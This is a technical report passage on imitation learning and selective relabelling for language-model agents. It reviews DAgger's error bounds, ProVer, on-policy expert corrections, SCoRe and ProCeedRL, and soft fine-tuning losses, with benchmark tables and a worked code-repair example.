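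HINT-SD chose 765 turns from 631 failed BFCL v3 runs, or about 1.2 per run, with a limit of three. GPT-5.4-mini searched the same runs independently, and its results give some support to these choices. It chose the same turn 85% of the time for faults that produced an explicit error. For faults of reasoning or memory, it chose the same turn 57% of the time and came within one turn 85% of the time. A three-turn window around each choice would therefore catch many of the near misses. However, the reference judgements also come from a model, and the two models may make the same mistakes.

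The student's faulty turns came later in the run as it improved. Over training, the share of chosen turns that were the ninth or later rose from 14.0% to 24.5%. A rule that always relabelled the opening of a run would increasingly have missed the student's mistakes.

Selective training also shortened each training step to 37 seconds, from 85 with OpenClaw-RL, and reduced peak memory from 126 to 85 gigabytes.

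A reasonable action can look like a mistake in hindsight. In one BFCL v3 run, a user asks an agent to book a flight. The agent expects a fare of $850, finds one of $300, and asks the user to confirm before it books. The user then asks for travel insurance as if the flight were already booked, and the agent tries to insure a booking that doesn't exist. HINT-SD marks the invalid insurance request, but it also marks the earlier question and advises the agent to book at once. Booking at once would have helped on the benchmark, but outside it a developer might not want to train an agent to spend money without checking a surprising price.

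### Testing a segment with fresh runs

ProVer, the method of Jung and colleagues, adds a test of the model's choice. For each task, the student makes eight attempts. If between one and three succeed, a judge compares the shortest successful run with the failures and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may explain the difference. The program restores the environment to its condition just before the segment and runs the student from there eight times. It does the same from just after the segment. The estimated benefit is the difference between the two success rates:

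$$\hat\Delta = \hat V_{\text{after}} - \hat V_{\text{before}}$$

If two of eight runs started before the segment succeed, and five of eight started after it do, the estimate is 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375. ProVer adds positive estimates to the GRPO advantage of every token the student wrote in the segment and ignores negative estimates. It reinforces good stretches of successful runs but doesn't relabel anything. Its experiments are still useful here because they include a comparison with random choice.

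The student in this comparison was a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights:

| Who chose the segment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (plain GRPO) | 93.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% |
| Random choice | 94.0% | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights | 98.5% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.3% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.3% | 47.2% | 43.8% |

Each judge beat random choice on all three tasks, even though the random segments went through the same test. The largest judge wasn't the best, so a developer may not need an expensive model. Some differences are small. On ALFWorld, the gap between 94.0% and 98.3% is about six games out of 134.

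On the Wikipedia questions, 58–72% of the judges' segments had a positive estimate, against 19.5% of the random ones. The judges' segments averaged 1.0 to 1.5 turns, so ProVer, like HINT-SD, usually chose about one turn, although its instructions also called for the shortest sufficient segment. A 16-step window may be far too wide for tasks like these, where one turn is a complete search or tool call. In Pokémon, though, a step may be a single button press, and a mistake can span many steps.

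If the student succeeds half the time from either end of a segment, the segment has no effect, but with only eight runs from each end it will still get a positive estimate about 40% of the time. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only positive estimates biases the result upwards. Here, the segment would get an average bonus of about 0.10, which is small compared with the advantage of 0.75 that a successful run gets when two of eight attempts succeed.

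A developer could use the same test to check low-scoring windows before having a teacher relabel them. If the student succeeds less often from the end of a window than from its start, the window probably did harm. But on tasks the student never completes, where relabelling could help most, both success rates are zero and the test can't detect harm.

The test added only 2% to 17% to the text the student generated in ProVer, because ProVer checked one segment per eligible task. But checking six windows of a 256-step Pokémon rollout, with 16 continuations per window, would take 24,576 steps if every continuation lasted 256 steps.

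Using a judge to choose segments doesn't always cost less than labelling every action. CriticSearch uses the same model as ProVer's judge to label every action in all eight runs. On ALFWorld, ProVer's judge cost 4.0 cents per update and CriticSearch cost 17.3, but on WebShop, ProVer's judge cost more, at 10.8 cents compared with 8.5.

### Training only on the worst moments

DAgger has the teacher label every situation the student reaches. With selective relabelling, some situations appear in the training data far more often than the student meets them. If $d_\pi(s)$ is how often the student reaches state $s$, and $P(\text{flag} \mid s)$ is the chance that the scorer flags its action there, the training data follow

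$$d_{\text{train}}(s) = \frac{d_\pi(s)\,P(\text{flag} \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} d_\pi(s')\,P(\text{flag} \mid s')}$$

Training only on the flagged windows can make a student worse even if every correction is right. Suppose the student often reads a file without being able to tell whether it contains the bug. In 70% of these cases it does, and the student should edit the file. In the other 30%, the student should open another file. The student currently always edits, so it is wrong 30% of the time. A perfect scorer flags only those cases, and a teacher that can tell the difference correctly opens another file. Because the student can't tell the cases apart, it learns to open another file every time and is now wrong 70% of the time. If the training data had included the cases where editing was right, the student would not have learned to always open another file.

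Real students can usually tell some of the cases apart, so the damage should be smaller. Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, varied the balance between successes and failures when training coding agents. When a run passes its tests, the student trains on its own actions from that run. When a run fails, a copy of the model receives reminders about what went wrong, and training pulls the student towards the copy's probabilities. They tested a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights on three software-repair benchmarks:

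| Weight on successes : weight on failures | Average share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.6% |
| 0.25 : 1 | 46.0% |
| 0.5 : 1 | 47.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 47.9% |
| 2 : 1 | 47.3% |
| 4 : 1 | 46.3% |

The equal balance of successes and failures did best on all three benchmarks. Luo and colleagues think that a low weight on successes weakens behaviour the student has already learned. The student trained mostly on failures still gained 4.4 points, compared with 6.3 at the equal balance. They didn't test training on failures alone, and they kept the sensible steps in the failed runs along with the mistakes. Training only on low-scoring windows would therefore be more lopsided than any setting in the table.

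With the reminder-based teacher used for every run, including successful ones, the student solved 46.0% of tasks. Letting the student copy its own successful runs instead added 1.9 points.

### Using the good windows

Step scores let a developer keep the good windows of successful and failed runs alike. If $B$ is the set of relabelled steps and $G$ a set of high-scoring steps, a simple combined loss is

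$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} -\log \pi_\theta(\tilde a_t \mid s_t) + \frac{\lambda}{|G|}\sum_{t \in G} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\tilde a_t$ is the teacher's action, $a_t$ is the student's own, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the good steps. The good steps require no teacher calls, but the developer has to keep out mistakes that the reward model scored too highly. Jung and colleagues tell their judge to leave out a malformed action even if the agent later recovered and succeeded, and the same rule would make sense here.

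Good examples help mainly by preventing forgetting. Suppose the student gives a sound action a probability of 0.9. Its loss on that example is only 0.11, so at first the example hardly changes the weights. If training on corrections then lowers the probability to 0.3, the loss rises to 1.20 and training on the example pushes the probability back up.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect in models that learned eight tasks one after another. After each task, the model answered some prompts from earlier tasks, and the highest-scoring answers went into the next round of training. Their measure of forgetting is *backward transfer*, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks by the end of the sequence:

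$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i<N}\left(a_{i,N} - a_{i,i}\right)$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $j$. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights gave these results:

| Old examples in the training data | Amount, relative to new data | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −13.93 |
| Original reference answers | 1% | −4.27 |
| The model's own high-scoring answers | 1% | −2.29 |
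| Original reference answers | 10% | −1.37 |
| The model's own high-scoring answers | 10% | −0.65 |
| The model's own low-scoring answers | 10% | −3.47 |

Even a few old examples prevented most of the forgetting. Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that the benefit comes from using the model's own text and not from answer quality alone. But the model's own low-scoring answers did worse than the reference answers. Quality also matters, so a relabelling loop should filter the steps it replays by quality.

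The filter could use the student's own confidence, measured by the average log-probability of its answer. At the 1% level, this gave a backward transfer of −2.08, about as good as scoring against the correct answers. But accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems was 59.6% instead of 67.7%, because confident wrong answers passed the filter.

These were single-turn tasks such as classification and summarising, with clear boundaries between tasks. An agent that trains on its own bad windows stays on the same task, so it may forget less, or forget different things. *CoT-Proxy* (2026), which trains small reasoning models on a stronger agent's actions, also treats forgetting as a risk and adds a replay term that keeps the student close to its initial model.

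In the Pokémon loop, some forgetting would never show in the results. Each iteration continues from the last saved position, so a student that forgot how to get through the first town would lose no milestones. To detect this forgetting, a developer would have to run the updated student from earlier saved positions and check whether it could still get past them.

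## How the teacher relabels a window

The teacher's part of the loop comes from DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues designed for programs that steer a car or play a platform game by copying an expert. They also explain in their analysis why it matters whose runs the training data come from, and how much a developer loses by labelling only some of the steps.

### The DAgger algorithm

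DAgger needs a teacher $\pi^*$ that can supply an action for any state. Iteration $i$ has four steps:

1. The teacher and the current student $\hat\pi_i$ share control of some runs. At each step the teacher acts with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the student acts. This gives the mixture policy $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$.
2. The teacher supplies its own action for every state these runs visited, including the states where the student acted.
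3. The new pairs of states and teacher actions join the pairs from all earlier iterations.
4. The next student trains on the whole dataset.

In the first iteration $\beta_1$ is usually 1, so the first dataset consists of ordinary teacher runs. After that, $\beta$ can drop straight to 0 or shrink gradually. At the end, the developer tests all the students on fresh tasks and keeps the best one.

Ross and colleagues tested this on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the teacher. A student that only copied the planner's runs often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumps from a distance, so its runs never showed what to do right next to an obstacle, and training on more of them didn't help. Students trained with DAgger also got stuck at first, but the planner then labelled those situations and later students jumped free. In a racing game with a human teacher, a student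 that only copied the human kept falling off the track however many laps it trained on. Training with DAgger stopped the falls after 15 iterations of one lap each.

Mario travelled slightly further when $\beta$ was halved at each iteration (3,030 units) than when it dropped to 0 immediately (2,980 units), on stages about 4,250 units long. Ross and colleagues suggest that an early student in full control filled the dataset with repeated examples of Mario stuck in one place, which could also happen in the Pokémon loop.

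### Why errors grow with the square of the run

Suppose a student that copies teacher runs chooses wrongly in 1% of the states those runs contain. Suppose also that after its first mistake it is lost, so every later step is wrong as well. With error rate $\epsilon$ and $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right) \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}$$

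where the approximation holds while $\epsilon T$ is small. A run of 8 steps has 0.35 wrong steps on average and a run of 64 steps has 17. The longer run has 8 times as many steps and 48 times as many mistakes.

Ross and colleagues give the general bound. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total cost of a run under policy $\pi$, with each step costing between 0 and 1. For a student with error rate $\epsilon$ on the teacher's states,

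$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Some problems really do produce quadratic growth, so nobody can improve the bound in general without further assumptions.

If the student's error rate is 1% in the states that *it* reaches, the expected number of wrong steps is $T\epsilon$, or 0.08 for the short run and 0.64 for the long one. Getting the rate that low is difficult because the states change whenever the student does. DAgger's main theorem shows that after enough iterations, at least one student in the series has a low error rate on its own states.

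A wrong step can also cost more than one unit. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

The growth is linear in $T$ if the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, because $u$ is then small. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the growth is quadratic again.

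For a code repair that a checker scores only at the end, $J$ is the probability of failure and $u$ is the largest drop in the teacher's chance of success. Opening `cart.py` barely lowers that chance, since a good programmer would find no fault there and open the other file. Submitting a useless edit lowers it to zero. An agent can submit at almost any step, so the worst case says little. The proof works equally well with the average harm $h$ of the student's actual disagreements with the teacher:

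$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = T\,\epsilon\,h$$

With 64 steps, an error rate of 1% and an average harm of 0.1, the student fails 6 percentage points more often than the teacher.

DAgger's guarantee has several conditions. The teacher must label every state the runs visit, and the average share of actions it takes must shrink towards zero. Each new student must fit all the data so far, or be updated by another method with a similar guarantee. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning roughly that it has a single lowest point and curves upward around it. The student must also be capable of matching the teacher on the collected data, because any remaining error there is added to the bound.

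Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity condition, so the theorem is only a guide for language models, and its bound may not hold. "Error" also needs a looser meaning, because two language models hardly ever write the same paragraph of reasoning, and a strict comparison would count nearly every step as a mistake. The bound is informative only if actions with the same effect count as the same action.

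### Labelling only the low-scoring steps

Selective relabelling breaks the first condition, because training directly reduces disagreements only on flagged steps. If $p$ is the share of steps the scorer flags, the excess cost splits in two:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = T\left[\,p\,\epsilon_F h_F + (1-p)\,\epsilon_U h_U\right]$$

The subscript $F$ marks flagged steps and $U$ unflagged ones. Suppose a run has 64 steps, the scorer flags 20% of them, and after training the student disagrees with the teacher on 2% of flagged steps and 5% of unflagged steps. Suppose also that each disagreement on a flagged step raises the probability of failure by 0.3 on average. If the scorer is good, each disagreement on an unflagged step adds only 0.01, and the student fails about 10 percentage points more often than the teacher. If the scorer misses serious mistakes and each unflagged disagreement adds 0.1, the gap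 is about 33 points. The training loss would be the same in both cases because it covers only flagged steps.

Whether selection is safe therefore depends on the scorer, which DAgger's theory does not include. A scorer that measures progress fits best here because $h$ is a drop in the chance of success, though $h$ is measured with the teacher taking over.

The other conditions are easier to meet. A developer can store the corrections from every iteration and train on all of them. The theorem applies to the best student in the series, which may not be the last, so it also helps to save each version and compare them on fresh tasks.

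### Relabelling steps 3 to 5

Suppose the developer sends steps 3 to 5 of the failed invoice repair to the teacher. These are the labels it might return:

| Step | Latest item in the history | Student's action | Teacher's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Two files use the discount function | Open `cart.py` | "The failing test is about an invoice." Open `invoice.py` |
| 4 | The text of `cart.py` | Edit the discount calculation | "This calculation is right, so I'll check the other file." Open `invoice.py` |
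| 5 | File saved | Run the failing test again | "That edit changed correct code." Undo the edit |

Each label corrects one step. The teacher's choice at step 3 doesn't change the record, so the history at step 4 still contains the text of `cart.py`, which the student opened. The teacher chooses `invoice.py` twice in this table, but the file's contents never appear in the history.

As a result, none of the three labels shows how to repair the fault. If the student learns to open `invoice.py`, its next run will reach a state that includes the file's text, and the teacher can then label the edit. In the worst case, the student learns one decision per iteration. A student that can already fix the bug when it sees the code will need fewer iterations.

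The labels also can't form a transcript. Placed one after another with the recorded observations, they would show an agent that opens `invoice.py` and receives the text of `cart.py`. Each label has to follow the history that the student actually produced, which makes three separate training examples:

$$(s_3, \tilde a_3), \quad (s_4, \tilde a_4), \quad (s_5, \tilde a_5)$$

Repeated queries to the teacher add computation, which *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, a post about the work of Lauffer and colleagues, lists as one of two practical objections to DAgger for language models. A run of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens has an average history of about 65,000 tokens, so a teacher that rereads the history for every label processes about 4.2 million tokens, 32 times the length of the run. A server that stores its calculations for the shared history between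 requests avoids most of this. Training can save computation in the same way. Li and colleagues, for example, pack examples with a shared history together and mask the loss so that the result is equivalent to training on them separately.

The developer also decides what the teacher sees. In DAgger, it sees only the state. Showing it the student's rejected action or the rest of the failed run can help it find a better action, but the label may then refer to things outside the student's history. A label that begins "instead of opening `cart.py`" makes no sense at $s_3$, because the student hasn't opened that file yet. If the teacher has seen the fault in `invoice.py`, it may also write more confidently than the evidence at $s_3$ supports, and the student will learn to guess confidently.

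The teacher can return a command alone or a command with reasoning. If it returns only a command, the developer has to decide what reasoning, if any, to put before it. Keeping the student's old reasoning could produce an example where the reasoning supports opening `cart.py` but the command opens `invoice.py`, which teaches the student to ignore its own reasoning. Leaving the reasoning out teaches the student to act without any. Having the teacher write both avoids these problems, but most of the label's tokens are then reasoning. If the reasoning has 60 tokens and the command has 3, about 95% of the target tokens are reasoning, and the student can lower its loss a good deal by learning the teacher's style while still opening the wrong file.

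### The teacher finishes the run

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight, which is very easy to imitate, so a student could lower its average disagreement by driving off the cliff. Similarly, a coding agent might submit immediately, which leaves no further steps to disagree about.

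An alternative, AggreVaTe, measures the cost of an action. The student acts until a randomly chosen step and then tries some action $a$. The teacher finishes the run, and the program records the total cost $\hat Q$ from $a$ onwards. The student then learns to choose actions with a low recorded cost. If the student opens `cart.py` at step 3 and the teacher goes on to repair the bug, the recorded cost is 0. The teacher has to finish a run for each recorded cost.

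The measurement can mislead when the teacher is much better than the student. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a short road between cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so the expert's results favour that road, and the student takes it and falls. In the invoice example, a strong teacher might succeed 88% of the time after `cart.py` and 90% after `invoice.py`, so the choice would hardly seem to matter, even though the student's chances were 15% and 65%.

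In Lauffer and colleagues' *on-policy expert corrections*, the student starts the task and the teacher takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The student later trains only on the teacher's part. The program rewrites the history in the teacher's usual format, and nothing in the history indicates that another model wrote the first part. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The teacher then found it, wrote a repair and tested it.

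This provides a complete recovery from the student's own mistakes, which the one-step labels in the table lack. Lauffer and colleagues also discard the run if the finished repair fails the tests. A single label can't be tested this way because nobody has carried out the action, which is the other practical objection to DAgger in Lauffer's post.

The drawback is that the states become more like the teacher's own as the window goes on. Only the teacher's first action follows a history that the student alone produced, and ten turns later, much of the relevant history comes from the teacher. The tests also check the repair only as a whole, so a wasteful step in a repair that passes still becomes a training target.

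Lauffer and colleagues compared this method with copying complete teacher runs, using students of 7 and 32 billion weights. On SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 repairs from real software projects, their method solved 14% more tasks in relative terms with the smaller student and 13% more with the larger one. Their final models solved 20.8% and 40.0% of the tasks. According to Lauffer's post, mixing both kinds of run worked best.

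Some runs that passed the tests still contained long stretches in which the student read one file after another, and training on them reinforced the habit. The researchers therefore also removed any run with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file reads. Even then, training the 32-billion-parameter student on its own successful runs made it worse. Loops that replay a student's good windows may have the same problem, though Luo and colleagues found that a similar step helped a different model.

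### The student resumes after a correction

In a third approach, the teacher changes one step and then hands control back to the student. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call their version SCoRe in *From Correction to Mastery*, later retitled *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*. The student first learns the format from a small set of complete teacher runs, then attempts a new problem. If its answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest error and rewrites that step, and the student continues from there. If the student goes wrong again, the teacher corrects the next error, up to five times.

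The teacher works in two stages. It first receives the whole run and the right answer, and identifies which step went wrong and why. It then receives this diagnosis and the history before that step, and writes one thought and one short piece of code. The second prompt includes an instruction not to write as though correcting a mistake, to avoid phrases like "instead of" that refer to the original error.

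In the invoice repair, the teacher would replace step 3 with the command to open `invoice.py`, and the student would read the file and try to fix it. If the repair worked, the whole corrected run, most of it written by the student, would become training data. Relabelling the original window gives the student examples of both avoiding the detour and getting out of it. The corrected run would only give examples of avoiding it, because that run never enters `cart.py`.

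Lyu and colleagues give a proof that their method reduces error growth from quadratic to linear. The proof assumes that the student's error rate is at most $\epsilon$ in the states it reaches itself, but then the expected number of errors over $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$ however the student was trained. Their proof lacks the step in DAgger's that shows the training produces such a student.

The measured gains from fine-tuning on the corrections are moderate. These are average scores on eight sets of mathematical and factual questions, which the agents answered with the help of code and web search:

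| Student | Copying teacher runs | Fine-tuning on corrected runs | With reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 42.5 | 45.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 38.3 | 41.9 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37.3 | 40.2 | 47.5 |

The 72-billion-parameter teacher scored 51.7. Corrections raised the student's score by about 3 points over copying, and the reinforcement learning that followed added another 5 to 7. Ordinary GRPO took the 7-billion-parameter student to 48.4, higher than corrections alone. Doubling the corrected runs from 5,000 to 10,000 brought no clear improvement.

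*ProCeedRL* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) corrects steps while the run is still in progress. A critic reads each action and its result and gives a score from 0 to 10. If the score is 3 or lower, the program rewinds the environment, a model uses the critic's comments to write a better action, and the run continues from the new action. This is the closest of these methods to the loop in this report, since both have a scorer, a cut-off and a replacement. Unlike that loop, it keeps the bad action from affecting the rest of the run, and it needs an environment that can go back a step. Without one, the critic has to judge the action before seeing its result.

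Their results suggest that correcting too many actions can be worse than correcting none. They trained a Qwen3 student with 8 billion weights to answer questions by searching the web, using reinforcement learning on a mixture of corrected and ordinary runs. It averaged 37.3% over five benchmarks, against 33.5% for the same kind of training without corrections. When they raised the cut-off so that the program replaced about twice as many actions, the score fell to 31.1%, barely above the student's 30.0% before this training. This may be because rewriting a poor action usually improved its score from their critic, while rewriting a good one could lower it.

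That supports selective correction, but the critic that chose the steps also judged the rewrites. Replacing an action also changes everything after it, whereas labelling a finished run does not, so relabelling good steps might do less damage than replacing them.

The correcting model doesn't have to be stronger than the student. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, the same student completed 47% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms by itself. With corrections switched on, it completed 69% when it served as its own critic and corrector, and about 64% when either of two larger models filled that role. Fine-tuning the student on successful corrected runs raised its score without corrections to 59%. A corrected run required 1.8 to 2.5 times as much generated text as an ordinary one.

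### Repairing the whole run afterwards

In *Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a larger model rewrites each poor run from beginning to end. The method, AutoTraj, started with 20,000 runs on 10,000 questions and classified 14,062 of them as poor because the answer was wrong or the text was too long, repetitive or full of words such as "maybe". A Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters rewrote these, and 7,178 of the rewrites (51%) passed the same checks.

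If the program runs the new tool calls and inserts their real results, the steps of a rewritten run are consistent with each other, unlike relabelled steps. But after the first changed step, the states in the run result from the rewriting model's actions. Training the student on these runs is therefore close to having it copy teacher runs again, on tasks where a weaker model failed.

The benefit also looks small. After fine-tuning alone, the student averaged 28.84 on four benchmarks with the repaired runs in its training data and 28.77 without them. Gong and colleagues call the difference a significant drop. One benchmark has only 30 problems, and the student trained without repairs solved one more of them. On the other three, repairs added 0.3 to 1.8 points.

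### DAgger on software repair

DAgger labels every state in a run without changing the run, and none of these methods does exactly that. In May 2026, Li and colleagues tested a method much closer to DAgger. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters as students and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder as the teacher. The students trained on 2,338 software repair tasks from SWE-Gym.

In each of five rounds they collected 512 runs, choosing the teacher or the student at random to act at each turn. The teacher labelled every turn, but only the student's turns needed an extra query because the teacher's own actions served as labels. They dropped runs that ended without a valid submission and trained the student on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss. In a second version, the student acted first and the teacher finished, as in AggreVaTe, but the student still trained on the teacher's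 actions rather than on costs.

This table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each student solved. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole run and training pulls its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The last two columns cover the 4-billion-parameter student, and the final one is the first column divided by the third.

| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion | Runs with a submission | Submissions that solved the task |
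|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% | 52.1% | 21% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% | 53.4% | 22% |
| SFT on teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% | 97.6% | 23% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% | 98.5% | 24% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% | 97.2% | 25% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% | 97.9% | 28% |

Much of the improvement over the untrained student comes from learning to submit a repair at all. The small student originally submitted one in about half its runs. SFT raised this to nearly all runs but hardly changed the quality of the submissions. DAgger-style training is the only method in the table that clearly raised quality as well. The quality comparison is rough because the untrained student may have submitted mainly on the easier tasks.

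The small DAgger-style student beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points, or about 18 of the 466 tasks that Li and colleagues could run. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of tasks alone, so this lead could partly be luck. The larger student had a similar lead of 3.6 points, and the top three methods ranked in the same order, so luck is less likely to explain the whole lead. On 100 repairs held out from SWE-Gym, the DAgger-style students also came first, beating the next-best method by one task and two tasks.

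Some of the comparisons are uneven. GRPO trained on only 293 tasks. SFT used the 684 teacher runs that passed their tests, whereas DAgger-style runs only had to end in a valid submission, which made many more of them available. A separate test addresses this for the small student by using equal amounts of training data. On 100 SWE-bench tasks, SFT peaked at 20% and fell to 19% with more data, while DAgger-style training reached 26%. On-policy distillation started slowly and was at 13% at the point where DAgger-style training was at 20%. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak early students, whose runs fail before they reach anything worth learning from.

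They also checked for covariate shift directly by letting the small students act alone and measuring how far their token probabilities were from the teacher's. With SFT, the distance fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger-style training, it stayed near 0.10. The rise under SFT would be expected if the student was fitting the teacher's states more and more closely and its own less well.

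The study departs from the original algorithm in ways that affect how to interpret its results. The teacher acted on every turn in the first round, 80% of turns in the second and 60% in the rest, which is 72% overall. DAgger's theory requires that share to shrink towards zero. At 60%, the chance that the student controls any given six turns in a row is $0.4^6$, or 0.4%, so it seldom went as far wrong as the agent in the invoice run. Each round also trained only on a fresh batch, without adding it to the earlier ones. The researchers dropped runs without a submission, which removed some of the runs where the student went furthest wrong and which a scorer would send to the teacher first.

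The study is good evidence for training on teacher actions in states that the student helped to reach. It used no process reward model, so it can't show whether labelling only a fifth of those states, chosen by a scorer, would have worked as well. The obvious follow-up would compare labelling the lowest-scoring fifth of turns with labelling a random fifth, keeping everything else the same.

### Closed teachers

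Relabelling needs only text from the teacher, while on-policy distillation needs the probabilities the teacher gives to the student's tokens. Lauffer notes that most commercial services don't provide these probabilities for arbitrary text. This is a strong practical reason to relabel when the best available teacher is a closed model.

The text may still be incomplete, because many commercial models reason at length before answering and their providers return only a summary of that reasoning or none of it. The developer then receives the command to open `invoice.py` without the full reasoning behind it. The developer can ask the teacher to include a short explanation in its visible answer. The student can learn from that explanation, but the teacher writes it separately from the hidden reasoning and may leave out the considerations that led to its decision. If the teacher needed 2,000 hidden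 tokens to rule out `cart.py`, a student trained on a two-sentence explanation learns to reach the conclusion without working through the reasoning. It may still choose correctly on familiar bugs but guess on new ones.

The teacher in the Pokémon loop, Gemini-3.1-pro, is a closed model of this kind, so the reasoning in its corrections presumably came from its visible responses.

Contracts are another obstacle, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models. Whether a small agent for a company's own code counts as a competitor depends on the wording. A developer should settle this before collecting thousands of labels, because removing their influence from a trained student would mean retraining it. An open-weight teacher such as Qwen3-Coder has a licence instead of terms of service. It also gives the developer the full text and the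 token probabilities, which may make up for somewhat weaker corrections.

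## The soft fine-tuning objective

After the teacher relabels the weak windows, the student trains on the new pairs of history and action. Karten and colleagues call this update "soft SFT" but give only its settings, not a formula, so "soft" could mean at least three things.

Li and colleagues write several training methods as versions of one formula, which helps to separate these meanings:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_s,\; a \sim p_a}\left[w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] - \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

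The student learns actions from a source $p_a$ in situations from a source $p_s$. The weight $w$ sets how much each example counts, and $\Omega$ is an optional penalty, often for moving away from an earlier version of the student.

| Method | Situations from | Actions from | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher runs | Teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Student | Advantage |
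| On-policy distillation | Student | Student | $\log(\pi_T/\pi_\theta)$ |
| DAgger-style training | Student and teacher together | Teacher | 1 |

In the relabelling loop, the situations come from the student's low-scoring windows and the actions from the teacher. With *soft targets*, the student learns how likely the teacher is to take each possible action. With *soft weights*, some corrections count more than others. A *gentle update* uses ordinary corrections but limits how far the student moves. For a situation $s$, the three losses are:

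| Reading | Loss |
|---|---|
| Soft targets | $-\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ |
| Soft weights | $-w\,\log \pi_\theta(\tilde a \mid s)$ |
| Gentle update | $-\log \pi_\theta(\tilde a \mid s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \parallel \pi_\theta)$, or the same with $\lambda = 0$ and small steps |

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\tilde a$ is the action it wrote as a label, and $\pi_0$ is the student before the update. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only if they are equal.

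Karten and colleagues' description of the Pokémon experiment slightly favours reading "soft" as a gentle update, because the only details they give about the term are the number of passes and the learning rate. They don't mention a penalty there, though they used one with a coefficient of 0.04 in the offline GRPO warm-up.

### Soft targets

Suppose that at step 3 of the invoice repair, the teacher would open `invoice.py` 60% of the time, open `cart.py` 30% of the time and search again 10% of the time. The student's probabilities for the same actions are 20%, 70% and 10%.

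A hard target uses only the teacher's top action. The loss is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$, and it keeps falling until the student opens `invoice.py` every time. The soft target uses all three probabilities:

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.2 + 0.3 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 1.30$$

This loss reaches its minimum of 0.90, the entropy of the teacher's choices, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The 0.40 gap between the loss and this minimum is the KL divergence from teacher to student.

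Logits are the raw numbers that a model turns into probabilities. For both losses, the gradient on each logit is the student's probability minus the target's, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction.

| | Open `invoice.py` | Open `cart.py` | Search again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Student | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Gradient, hard target | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Gradient, soft target | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

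Both losses shift probability from `cart.py` to `invoice.py`, but the hard target's gradient is about twice as large. The hard target also makes another search less likely, even though the student already searches as often as the teacher. Once the student matches the teacher, the soft gradient is zero, but the hard gradient is still (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1).

The search results at this step gave little reason to prefer either file, so the student should not put nearly all its probability on one. The soft target lets it spread probability across both.

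A *temperature* $\tau$ controls how soft the target is. It divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. At $\tau = 2$ the teacher's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At $\tau = 0.5$ they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and they approach the hard target as $\tau$ nears zero. Developers raise the temperature when a teacher is almost certain, so the student also learns how the teacher ranks the unlikely options. They usually apply the same temperature to the student during training and multiply the loss by $\tau^2$ to keep the gradients from shrinking.

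A real teacher spreads its probability over tokens rather than three complete actions, so the loss compares the two models at every token of the label:

$$-\sum_{j}\sum_{v} \pi_T(v \mid s, \tilde a_{<j})\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid s, \tilde a_{<j})$$

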